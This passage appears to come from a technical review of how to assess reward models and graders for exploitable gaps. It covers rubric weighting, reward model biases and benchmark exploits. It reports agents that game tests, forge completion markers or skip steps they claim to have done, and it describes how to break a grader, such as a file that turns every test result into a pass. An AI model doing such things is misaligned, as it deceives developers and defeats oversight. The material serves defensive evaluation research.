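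Experts' time is limited too. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team building a teaching chatbot for 12 weeks. The team's experts tired of repetitive tasks and struggled to write criteria because they knew little about AI. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model play several experts instead, such as a linguist and an AI researcher. Each role proposes up to ten criteria, and a merging step removes duplicates and contradictions and keeps at most 20. For a vulnerability assessment, the contradictions are worth keeping, because a reward that settles one the wrong way will push the model away from what the developer wants. In the nutrition study, for example, a model's criterion called for answers to explain the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted them to avoid the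 term.

### Past failures and unexpected habits

Catalogues of known exploits are another source of dimensions, since each exploit points to a quality that was missing. *HARVE* (2026) lists ways a legal answer can score well with a reward model without being good, including citing fake cases, padding with Latin maxims and removing necessary caveats. An assessor can turn these into dimensions such as genuine sources and appropriate caution. For coding agents, *Terminal Wrench* (2026) contains 3,632 exploit runs from 331 tasks. In 2,243 of those runs, the agent's code passed the tests without implementing any real logic. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also includes agents that forge completion markers or skip required checks, so a list for agents should include whether the agent did the steps it reported. Catalogues cover only exploits that somebody has already caught, usually in a few fields.

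Some newer methods look for habits without starting from a list. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a tool that breaks a model's internal representation of a text into many features people can describe in words. Comparing how often these features occur in different models' answers showed, for instance, that GPT-OSS-120B used tables much more often than a Qwen3 model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) looks for such features in preference data, before any training. It ranks them by how strongly people's choices favour or penalise them within each topic, and keeps a result only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data. The assessor still has to decide whether a habit is a fault. These methods are also unlikely to detect a fabricated source, which can look just like a real one.

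### Turning opinions into weights

The simplest way to get weights is to ask people for them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a survey in which 1,396 people scored the importance of seven attributes of AI answers from 0 to 100. Helpfulness had the highest average score (89.6), followed by factuality (88.7), and matching the user's values had the lowest (54.2). Dividing each average by the sum of all seven (545.6) gives helpfulness a weight of 0.16 and matching the user's values a weight of 0.10. The weights are close together partly because the survey didn't make people choose between attributes, and 33 participants gave all seven the same score.

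In a discrete choice experiment, participants have to make trade-offs. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that they choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes, and researchers infer the relative weights from those choices. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) used this method and found that people would pay $9.45 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations for non-sensitive tasks, and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. Weights can therefore change with the task, and an assessor may need a separate set for each main use of the model.

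The same method works on pairs of outputs. A common model assumes that, if a share p of raters choose output A over output B,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ wᵢ (qᵢ of A − qᵢ of B)

where qᵢ is the quality of an output on dimension i. Suppose an assessor prepares three pairs of answers and gets these results:

- A is one point more accurate and otherwise equal. 73 per cent choose A, so accuracy has a weight of about 1.0.
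- A is one point more accurate, but B is one point better sourced. 60 per cent choose A, a difference of 0.4, so sourcing has a weight of about 0.6.
- A is one point better sourced, but B is one point more agreeable. 55 per cent choose A, a difference of 0.2, so agreeableness has a weight of about 0.4.

Dividing by the total gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the true weights in the earlier worked example. But the method needs many judgements. With 100 per pair, the standard error of the agreeableness weight is 0.36, almost as large as the weight, because the estimate combines the errors of all three comparisons. With 1,000 per pair, it falls to 0.12.

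More seriously, forced choices can reproduce the mistakes the assessment is meant to find. Raters who can't recognise a fake source will give sourcing a low weight. If similar raters' choices also trained the reward model, the reward weights and the supposed true weights will match, and the index will show no distortion. The assessor should therefore tell raters which answer has the sound sources, or recruit people with the time and knowledge to check.

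People also reward different things from those they call important. In Chen and colleagues' data, length, formatting and refusal language were associated with ratings at least as strongly as the text features chosen to represent the survey's attributes, although the survey had not asked about any of them. People who asked in written comments for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, but their scores for the seven attributes did not predict that weight. An assessor will probably learn more by asking whether an answer should be half as long than by asking how much brevity matters.

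Another option is to infer the weights from overall scores, usually by fitting a linear formula. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) proves that this can reverse the criteria's order of importance when people's real preferences are not linear and the sample is unbalanced. Suppose a dangerous error makes a medical answer worthless, but almost every answer in the sample is free of such errors. In a linear fit, accuracy may then explain little of the variation in overall scores and get a low weight. The paper's alternative method assumes only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall score.

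### When raters disagree

Recruiting more raters gives a more precise average but doesn't make them agree. In the survey that Chen and colleagues analysed, scores for matching the user's values had a standard deviation of 26.3 points. The standard error of the average is 0.7 points for 1,396 such scores and would be about 12 points for a five-person panel from the same population.

Even a precise average may describe few of the people it covers. A rater one standard deviation above the average gives the values dimension a score of 80.5, and a rater one standard deviation below gives it 27.9. Suppose the reward weight equals the average of 54.2, λ is 0.5 and all other weights stay the same. The distortion index for values is then 1.0 at the average, 0.84 for the first rater and 1.47 for the second. The same model may therefore neglect values for the first rater and overdo them for the second.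 Calculating the ranking at both ends of this range shows whether it depends on whose weights the assessor uses.

The weights also depend on who the raters are. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three sets of human preference data and found that raters in all of them penalised concise answers, but about three times as strongly in one as in another. Professional reviewers also weigh quality dimensions differently from one another. Kitch and Shah used reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, to estimate that nearly 16 per cent of decisions on papers would change if all reviewers combined their scores for soundness, presentation and contribution in the same way.

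### More tools, more dimensions

The list grows longer when the model is an agent that uses tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one dimension, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. They also assume that a fixed fraction α of all pairs of tools adds another, such as whether the agent passes the output of one tool properly to the other. With T tools, the number of dimensions N is then

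N ≥ T + α · T(T − 1)/2

Suppose α is 0.2 and the evaluation has one check per tool. Ten tools form 45 pairs, of which nine interact, so the checks cover 10 of 19 dimensions, or 53 per cent. Fifty tools form 1,225 pairs, of which 245 interact, so the checks cover 50 of 295 dimensions, or 17 per cent. Wang and Huang's second proposition is that coverage approaches zero as the number of tools grows if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², which they consider the normal case. Each new tool takes about the same work to connect, but more work than the last to test with every existing tool.

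The result depends on α staying constant as tools are added. With α at 0.2, the average tool interacts with 1.8 others in the ten-tool system and 9.8 in the fifty-tool system. If it still interacted with only 1.8 others, the larger system would have 45 interacting pairs and 95 dimensions, and coverage would remain at 53 per cent. Wang and Huang cite Fred Brooks's observation that the channels between software modules grow quadratically, and argue that there would be no advantage in combining tools that never interact. Neither point rules out a system in which each tool works with only a few others. An assessor can check this by using the agent's logs to count the pairs of tools that exchange data.

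The proposition also says that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a given level of coverage. Wang and Huang base this step on their first result, which shows that distortion exists but not that it grows as coverage falls. Suppose every dimension has a true weight of 1, λ is 0.5 and quality is 2√e as before. If each covered dimension has a reward weight of 1, the agent delivers about 95 per cent of the attainable value with either ten or fifty tools. If the reward weights instead always add up to the same total as the true weights, each covered dimension gets a larger reward weight as coverage shrinks, and the agent delivers 90 per cent with ten tools and 67 per cent with fifty. Wang and Huang suggest an experiment that could settle the matter, but they do not report having run it. Researchers would give the same model tool sets of different sizes and measure quality on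 dimensions the evaluation leaves out.

Nadaf's software also adjusts its coverage-based index for the number of tools. With ten tools, it multiplies each value by about 6.6 and caps the result at 1. Every dimension with an initial value above 0.15 therefore gets a 1, so the index can't rank those dimensions against each other.

### Whether one overall judge is enough

Nobody would need to count pairs if one judge could assess everything the agent did. Wang and Huang reply that a single score is a single dimension of feedback. This conflicts with their own index, under which a score that weighted every quality properly would cause no distortion.

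The reply is correct about diagnosis, since a developer can't learn from a score of seven out of ten whether accuracy or sourcing was poor. Wang and Huang also object that a single score doesn't control changes in the agent's work that leave the score the same. But if the score weighs every quality correctly, those changes don't affect the work's true value either, so they don't need to be controlled. Using more scores also doesn't guarantee that more qualities are covered, since ten scores that all rise with length measure little besides length.

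### A detailed rubric with gaps

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Scale AI that shows how much a long list of checks can miss. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming at least three symptoms. A grader decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the share of the total weight that those criteria carried. In each field, the researchers trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models from different companies served as reference judges and were not used in training.

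At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

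A better grader did not repair the rubric. The reference judges compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the stronger grader. When they applied the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model |
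|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics had about 26 criteria per prompt, with 90.2 per cent of their weight rewarding answers for containing something and only 8.6 per cent for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Longer answers met more criteria, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The rubrics in effect gave conciseness a negative weight, and it fell more than any other dimension. A dimension's name can also mislead. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that answers met rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, yet the safety rating fell slightly. The rubric had rewarded disclaimers, which are easier to produce than safe advice.

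The single overall rating reflected a decline that 26 criteria did not, which is further evidence against measuring coverage by the number of scores. But the judges had rated the individual dimensions first, and their instructions drew attention to factual errors, both of which may have affected the overall rating. Also, nobody trained a model against the overall rating, and training might have exposed gaps in it too.

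Compared with the weak grader, the stronger grader reduced the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. The remaining fall is consistent with the gaps in the rubric, but Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the gaps caused it. They ran each training configuration once and did not test a rebalanced rubric.

Omitting a criterion may also be less harmful than reversing it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, cites an experiment in which reversed rubrics cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete ones caused a smaller decline. An assessor should therefore look first for wanted qualities that the reward penalises.

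### Dimensions that nobody listed

Factual correctness and conciseness would be on almost any list, so an assessor could have found the gaps in these rubrics before training. OpenAI's goblin problem would have been harder to anticipate, because nobody would have thought to list goblins as a dimension for a chatbot. The index assigns no value to an unlisted dimension, so a reader of the ranking can't tell whether an omission is harmless or dangerous. Even large expert projects don't aim for completeness. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), for example, used panels of experts to build criteria for Russian-language models and put rigour ahead of covering every dimension.

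One partial check compares people's overall judgements of a partly trained model's answers with the scores predicted from the weighted dimensions. If people like the answers less than predicted, a dimension may be missing or a weight may be wrong. The discrepancy doesn't identify a missing dimension, so someone still has to read the answers that people unexpectedly disliked.

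## Measuring what a reward model rewards

An assessor has to measure the reward weights in the distortion index, because nobody specifies how much a learned reward model should reward each quality. One way to measure a weight is to change one attribute of an answer and record how much the score changes. Comparing the result with human preference shows where the reward model is likely to mislead a policy, but is less informative about how strongly the policy will respond.

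### Scoring pairs of answers

The simplest way to measure how much a reward model rewards an attribute is to compare the average scores of answers with and without it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson et al., 2024) explains why this can mislead. Suppose the negative film reviews in a sample contain more typos than the positive ones. The difference between the averages then includes the effect of the typos, and it could be large even if the reward model ignored sentiment.

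Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem, because the two answers in each pair differ, as nearly as possible, in one attribute only. The assessor takes a set of prompts and answers, has a language model rewrite each answer to add or remove the attribute, scores both versions and averages the differences:

effect of the attribute = average of (score with it − score without it)

Adding an attribute to answers that lack it can have a different effect on the reward from removing it from answers that have it, so Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately. The effect of adding it is usually more useful for predicting what training will add to a policy's answers.

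The assessor then shows the same pairs to human raters. A standard reward model relates score differences to raters' choices with the same formula that was used to estimate the true weights from pairs of outputs, so reward weights and true weights are on the same scale. Suppose padded answers score 0.8 points more than concise ones on average. By that formula, 69 per cent of raters should choose the padded version, but only 40 per cent do. If the difference between the two versions counts as one unit of brevity, brevity has a reward weight of −0.8 and a true weight of about 0.4.

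The conversion works only if nobody has rescaled the score. Nadaf found that the typical score gap between preferred and rejected answers, across four kinds of comparison, was 4.5 to 9.4 points for one reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 for another. To compare reward models, an assessor can divide each effect by the standard deviation of the scores, as Reber and colleagues do.

A feature's reward weight also depends on the prompts. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) measured the effect of list formatting on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. The effect was 0.02 points over a broad mixture of prompts, indistinguishable from zero, but 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. An assessor who measured only the broad average would miss a strong preference for lists in one common use.

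### Why the assessor should rewrite twice

A language model told to change one feature of a text usually changes others. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction. To see how much this matters, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the first letter affected a reward model's score. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. The two-point difference probably comes from the typos, but a simple comparison of the scores would attribute it to the initial vowel.

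Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. When GPT-4o put the initial vowel back, the third version had no typos either, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the second and third versions gives the expected effect of zero. For an answer y that has the attribute, the estimate is

score of add(remove(y)) − score of remove(y)

and for an answer that lacks it

score of add(y) − score of remove(add(y))

The calculation leaves out the original answer, so both versions it compares share the rewriter's habits. As Reber and colleagues increased the proportion of misspelt words, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

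They prove that the method's estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's effect. The first assumption is doubtful for some attributes, such as length. A rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and delete them when it shortens one, and a second rewrite does not cancel this difference. An assessor should read a sample of the pairs and repeat the measurement with other rewriters. Wang and colleagues used three rewriters from different companies. For the same answer, the score differences from any two of them correlated at only about 0.5, so an average over many answers is far more reliable than a single pair.

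On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. Much of the well-known bias towards long answers may therefore reflect other differences between the long and short answers in the test data. Reber and colleagues also examined a reward model built to remove the biases of an earlier one. Its length bias had fallen by less than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity. The second rewrite adds little expense, since rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

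### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used the double rewrite to study length, structure (such as bullet points), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute they made 100 pairs in which one answer had an inflated amount of it, and three people judged each pair. They then calculated two rates for the reward models. In the formulas, Δs is the score of the inflated version minus that of the other, h is 1 if most raters chose the inflated version and 0 otherwise, and 1[Δs > 0] is 1 if the inflated version scored higher and 0 otherwise:

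skew = average of 1[Δs > 0]

miscalibration = average of |1[Δs > 0] − h|

Skew is the share of pairs in which the inflated version scored higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model's preference differed from that of the raters' majority. The study covered four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. Overall, skew was more than 60 per cent and miscalibration was about 40 per cent.

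A high skew can reflect human preferences rather than a fault in the model. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time, but people liked structure too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. An assessor needs to measure both skew and disagreement, as the results for sycophancy show. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on roughly 40 per cent of pairs, because the two often chose the flattering answer in different pairs. The language-model judges chose the flattering answer more often than people did, in about 75 to 85 per cent of cases compared with about half.

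Some of this disagreement comes from the raters. A majority vote of three people is a noisy standard, as Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge, and a second panel would not have agreed perfectly with the first. An assessor can recruit two panels and use the disagreement between them as a baseline for the reward model's disagreement with human raters.

The preference data partly explain the biases. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the four reward models, raters chose the structured answer 65.5 per cent of the time when only one of the two had structure, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one had jargon. The trained models amplified these modest tendencies. On average across the five attributes, an increase in the attribute correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices on the test pairs.

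Where answers are plainly right or wrong, the assessor can use correctness as the standard instead. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, the model chose between an incorrect answer and a correct one of similar length, then between the same incorrect answer and a padded version of the correct one. An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. The oldest of the five did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did worse because their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and had overcorrected. A policy trained against the oldest model would be likely to pad its answers, and one trained against one of these newer models might leave out too much. Published findings about reward models in general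 therefore can't replace measurements of the one a developer intends to use.

The same study found two biases, each of which had the same direction in every reward model. When the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly, the models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. A system trained with such a reward model may therefore express honest doubt too rarely and agree with users too often.

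### Searching for biases nobody listed

All these tests need somebody to name the attribute first. Wang and colleagues automated that step. They call an attribute a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average while a capable language model, acting as judge, prefers the version without it in more than half of pairs. Their search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests to confirm a conspiracy theory:

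1. Six open language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same prompt and proposes features that might explain the difference. Merging similar proposals leaves 64 candidates.
3. A rewriter adds each candidate feature to existing answers. The program measures the change in reward and drops some of the weakest candidates, then drops some of those the judge likes most.
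4. From the rest, it keeps the 16 that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge.
5. A language model proposes four variations on each survivor, and the program tests these together with the survivors. After five rounds of testing, ten candidates remain.
6. The program retests these on new prompts with three rewriters and applies a strict correction for the number of candidates. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything they do not consider undesirable.

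For Skywork-V2-8B, this left 17 candidates in seven topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search reached it by accident. A typo in one sampled answer made "spelling errors" the first candidate, but these lowered the score. Variations led to repeated words, which also lowered it, then to extra spacing, which raised it by 0.91 points, and finally to triple spaces.

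Another finding, more important for honesty, is that the reward model favoured a short, unsourced quotation attributed to a named official in answers about plausible but invented events. The researchers then tested the broader habit of inventing subtle false details about such events. Adding such details raised the reward score by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 16 per cent of pairs.

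The judge's verdicts determine what counts as a bias, and some are debatable. For example, one of the ten confirmed biases is recommending a mental health professional to a distressed user who believes in a conspiracy theory, which might be patronising in one conversation and sensible in another. The search can also miss biases. When the researchers planted known preferences in a reward model, the proposal step found them most reliably if a fair number of the sampled answers had the preferred attribute and a fair number didn't. The later variations partly make up for this, since they uncovered the triple-space bias even though none of the sampled answers had triple spaces.

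*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model that is shown two answers and which one scored higher, and suggests behaviours that might explain the difference. A rewriter adds each suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion counts as successful if the lower score rises and the higher one falls, and the language model is trained further to prefer successful suggestions. Testing both directions gives some protection against rewriting errors. A rewriter that tidies every answer would tend to raise both scores, so a false explanation would be more likely to fail the removal test.

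On one reward model, 48.4 per cent of the trained explainer's suggestions succeeded in both directions, compared with 35.6 per cent for GPT-4o. Since more than half failed, an assessor should treat each suggestion as a hypothesis. The method produced six suspected biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model. They include two that few people would put on a list of quality dimensions: a preference for answers that restate the user's details to seem thorough, and a preference for answers with precise confidence figures that make them look better calibrated.

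*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) presents REFORM, a method that finds a reward model's errors without a list of attributes. REFORM uses the reward model's own scores to steer a language model, as it writes, towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly. A good answer must stay good and a bad one bad, so that a surprising score reveals an error. The method then trains the reward model on these failures. For a vulnerability assessment, someone still has to work out what the failures have in common before adding an attribute to the list.

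### Looking inside the reward model

An assessor with full access to a reward model might hope to read its weights directly. Nadaf's *reward-lens* library starts from the fact that the last step in many reward models is simple. The model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

r = w · h + b

Each layer adds a contribution to h, so the score splits exactly into one part per contribution. In the two reward models that Nadaf studied, the largest parts usually came from the last few layers.

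The size of a component's direct contribution to a reward model's score is an unreliable guide to its causal effect. To measure causal effect, Nadaf replaced a component's output for a preferred answer with its output for the rejected answer and ran the rest of the model again. On one pair of answers, the largest contribution came from a component in the last layer, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points, because everything after it depended on that output. The rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and its causal effect averaged −0.256 for one reward model and −0.027 for the other. Each average covers only three pairs of answers, so these results don't establish a negative relationship.

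This matters for the step in Wang and Huang's procedure that calculates reward weights from the reward model's internals. The natural tool is a gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as some internal quantity changes slightly. Nadaf did not test gradients. Unlike direct contributions, gradients take later layers into account, but they are also linear approximations and describe a much smaller change than rewriting an answer does. An assessor who uses gradients to calculate weights should check several of the weights against counterfactual pairs.

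The library's other results also call for caution. Its built-in tests for length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy and repetition use only one to three pairs of answers each. On two pairs, the Skywork reward model appeared to penalise sycophancy heavily, but in a different test from the same library, moving the model's internal state along a direction associated with agreement raised the score. Moving it along the directions for confidence and for hedging also raised the score, although the two are near opposites, so these directions probably capture something more general than their names suggest. Nadaf describes the built-in pairs as diagnostic and recommends that users supply their own. High values of the library's "distortion index" indicate neglect, whereas high values of Wang and Huang's indicate excess.

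### Testing under optimisation pressure

Counterfactual pairs show how the score responds to small, deliberate changes, but training can raise the score in any way that works. Best-of-n selection imitates this with little compute. The policy generates n answers to each prompt, and the answer the reward model scores highest is kept. As n grows, the assessor tracks the reward, the frequency of any suspect attribute, and an independent judgement of quality. If the reward keeps rising while quality levels off or falls, the policy has begun to exploit the reward model's errors.

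Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the best-known demonstration of overoptimization in their 2022 paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its scores. As they selected outputs more strictly by a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and could then fall.

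They measured the strength of selection by how far it moves the policy from its starting point, using the same KL divergence that appears as a penalty in training. Suppose a share F of the policy's answers score below a given answer. Choosing the best of n makes that answer n·Fⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

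provided that no two answers tie. The result is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at n = 16, 3.2 at n = 64 and 4.5 at n = 256. Quadrupling the number of answers thus adds only about 1.4 nats at most, and reinforcement learning can take a policy much further from its starting point than any affordable n.

Best-of-n can also only reveal flaws that the policy already produces. Suppose the reward model always scores answers with a particular flaw above answers without it. If 1 per cent of the policy's answers have the flaw, the chance that the best of 64 has it is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47 per cent. If only one answer in 10,000 has it, the chance is 0.6 per cent. The test therefore works much better for common habits, such as padding, than for rare ones.

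If a habit becomes more common as n increases, that doesn't prove the reward model favours it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that selection can amplify a bias even under unbiased reward models if the policy's better answers tend to contain it. Counterfactual pairs, in which the two answers differ only in the habit, can show whether the reward model favours the habit itself or other qualities of the answers that contain it.

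### Whether trained policies pick up the same biases

Most of these studies examine only the reward model. Reber and colleagues say it is not completely clear how a measured effect will influence a trained model's behaviour, and Fein and colleagues did not examine the question. The most direct evidence comes from *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which trained two small language models against the same reward model, once in its original form and once after a repair that made it depend less on several surface attributes. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the answers.

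| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | repaired | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | repaired | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training against the original reward model raised verbosity and sycophancy in both policies, and training against the repaired one gave lower values for both measures. This is good evidence that biases in a reward model carry over into the policy. But with the same reward model, verbosity rose by 0.21 in one policy and 0.04 in the other, so an assessor can use a reward weight to predict the direction of a policy's change but not its size. The experiment also covers only one reward model, two small policies and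 two fairly common faults.

Wang and colleagues warn that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because the answers involved are so unlike anything it writes. For example, a policy that never produces triple spaces never receives the extra reward for them. Praise for the user's vigilance, another bias the search confirmed, already appeared in about a third of the sampled answers to conspiracy theorists, so it is much more likely to increase in training. An assessor should therefore record each attribute's reward weight and how often the starting policy shows it. Rare attributes should stay on the list, because the policy may still produce them during a long training run.

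### Whether repairs hold

A developer who has found a bias can retrain the reward model on examples that penalise it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added one of the five attributes to each of a set of rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep scoring these below the better answer. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. Before retraining, the reward models had favoured structure about as often as people did and sycophancy less often, so penalising these attributes pushed the models away from human preference. A developer should penalise only the attributes that measurement shows to be over-rewarded.

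Another method edits the reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues find the direction in its internal state that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and subtract the part of the state that lies along it:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. For the oldest reward model, the edit cut the rank correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 on new data. Average accuracy across all five models on a general test fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The right strength varies. A similar edit aimed at overconfidence more than doubled one model's ability to match stated confidence to correctness when α was 1, but destroyed that ability when α was 1.5.

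The edit could not reduce sycophancy, meaning agreement with users who were wrong, without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss. The reward model's signal for agreement seems to overlap with signals it needs for judging quality. If so, assessors should expect some sycophancy to remain after a simple repair and keep testing the policy for it.

Liu and colleagues repair a reward model by changing only its final weights, w, and choose which attributes to correct for each new set of prompts. On a test in which the better answer has the less appealing style, average accuracy over five reward models rose from 32.8 to 50.8 per cent, about what guessing would score. He and colleagues retrained three reward models on examples of the biases their explainer had found, and scores on a test of reward hacking rose by 7.6, 8.5 and 1.0 percentage points. Retraining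 on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced well over half of each gain. On a separate test of bias, the targeted examples accounted for most of the improvement in two of the three models. Without a comparison against ordinary data, a developer could easily credit a targeted repair with gains that came from additional data.

Earlier measurements no longer apply once a reward model has been repaired, so the developer needs to measure every attribute again, including those the repair did not target, and then repeat the best-of-n test. Liu and colleagues ran that test on their repaired reward model with up to 256 answers per prompt, and found that the selected answers were less verbose and similar in quality. Pathmanathan and Huang report that the quality of generated answers held up under best-of-n selection and two kinds of training. Neither result shows what would happen in a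 much longer training run.

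## Searching tests, graders and environments for exploits

When a program calculates the reward, the assessor looks for exploits, which are ways to pass without doing the task, because there are no learned preferences to measure. Recent searches have found exploits in many widely used benchmarks. The number found depends on who attacks, what the attacker can see and how the assessor confirms the results.

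### What the grader trusts

In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks, a coding agent must fix a reported fault in real software. The grader applies the agent's changes to a copy of the software, restores the test files specified for the task, and runs the tests. It leaves any other files the agent has added, so an agent can add one that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every reported result to a pass. Better tests would not prevent this, because the agent's code runs in the same environment that produces the grader's results.

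To find such flaws, an assessor asks what the model can read, what it can alter, what the tests don't cover and which signals the grader accepts without checking. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sorted the causes of known incidents into eight classes and then audited ten popular benchmarks for agents. The right-hand column shows the number of benchmarks in which each class was a main flaw. Four benchmarks had two main flaws.

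| Class | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Misplaced trust in output | The grader believes results that the agent can influence | 4 |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs or interprets material from the agent | 2 |
| Weak text matching | Expected words earn credit without a correct answer | 1 |
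| Gaps in the logic | The checks test something easier than the task | 1 |
| Manipulation of a model judge | The agent's output contains instructions that sway the judge | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it does not need | 0 |

A class of flaws with a count of zero can still make other flaws easier to exploit. For example, open internet access is harmless until somebody publishes the test's answers online, where the system can look them up.

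### From reconnaissance to a working exploit

Wang and colleagues ran the audit with BenchJack, a tool that guides a coding agent through three stages. The first is reconnaissance, in which the agent installs the benchmark and works out how an evaluation starts, which functions calculate the score, and what files and permissions a model under test would have. The agent then maps every point where the grader handles something the model controls.

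In the second stage, the agent checks this map against the eight classes and inspects individual tasks. Simple search rules can detect some flaws, such as a grader that runs text as code, but they often miss logic errors. The agent records the location and severity of each suspected flaw.

In the third stage, the agent turns these suspicions into a program that raises the benchmark's official score without solving any task. The program must start the evaluation normally and use only the information and actions available to a model during the test. The agent revises the program until it meets these conditions and raises the score on as many tasks as possible. This makes the audit easier to trust, because anyone can check the program's score, which is easier than verifying a suspected flaw.

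BenchJack reported 219 flaws and produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks, with near-perfect scores on nine. The number of flaws is a poor guide to the risk, though, because most affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and one benchmark-wide flaw can matter more than dozens of single-task flaws. BenchJack also had the grader's source code, which models under test often can't see, so its scores prove that exploits exist but not that a model would find them.

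### Loops of attack and repair

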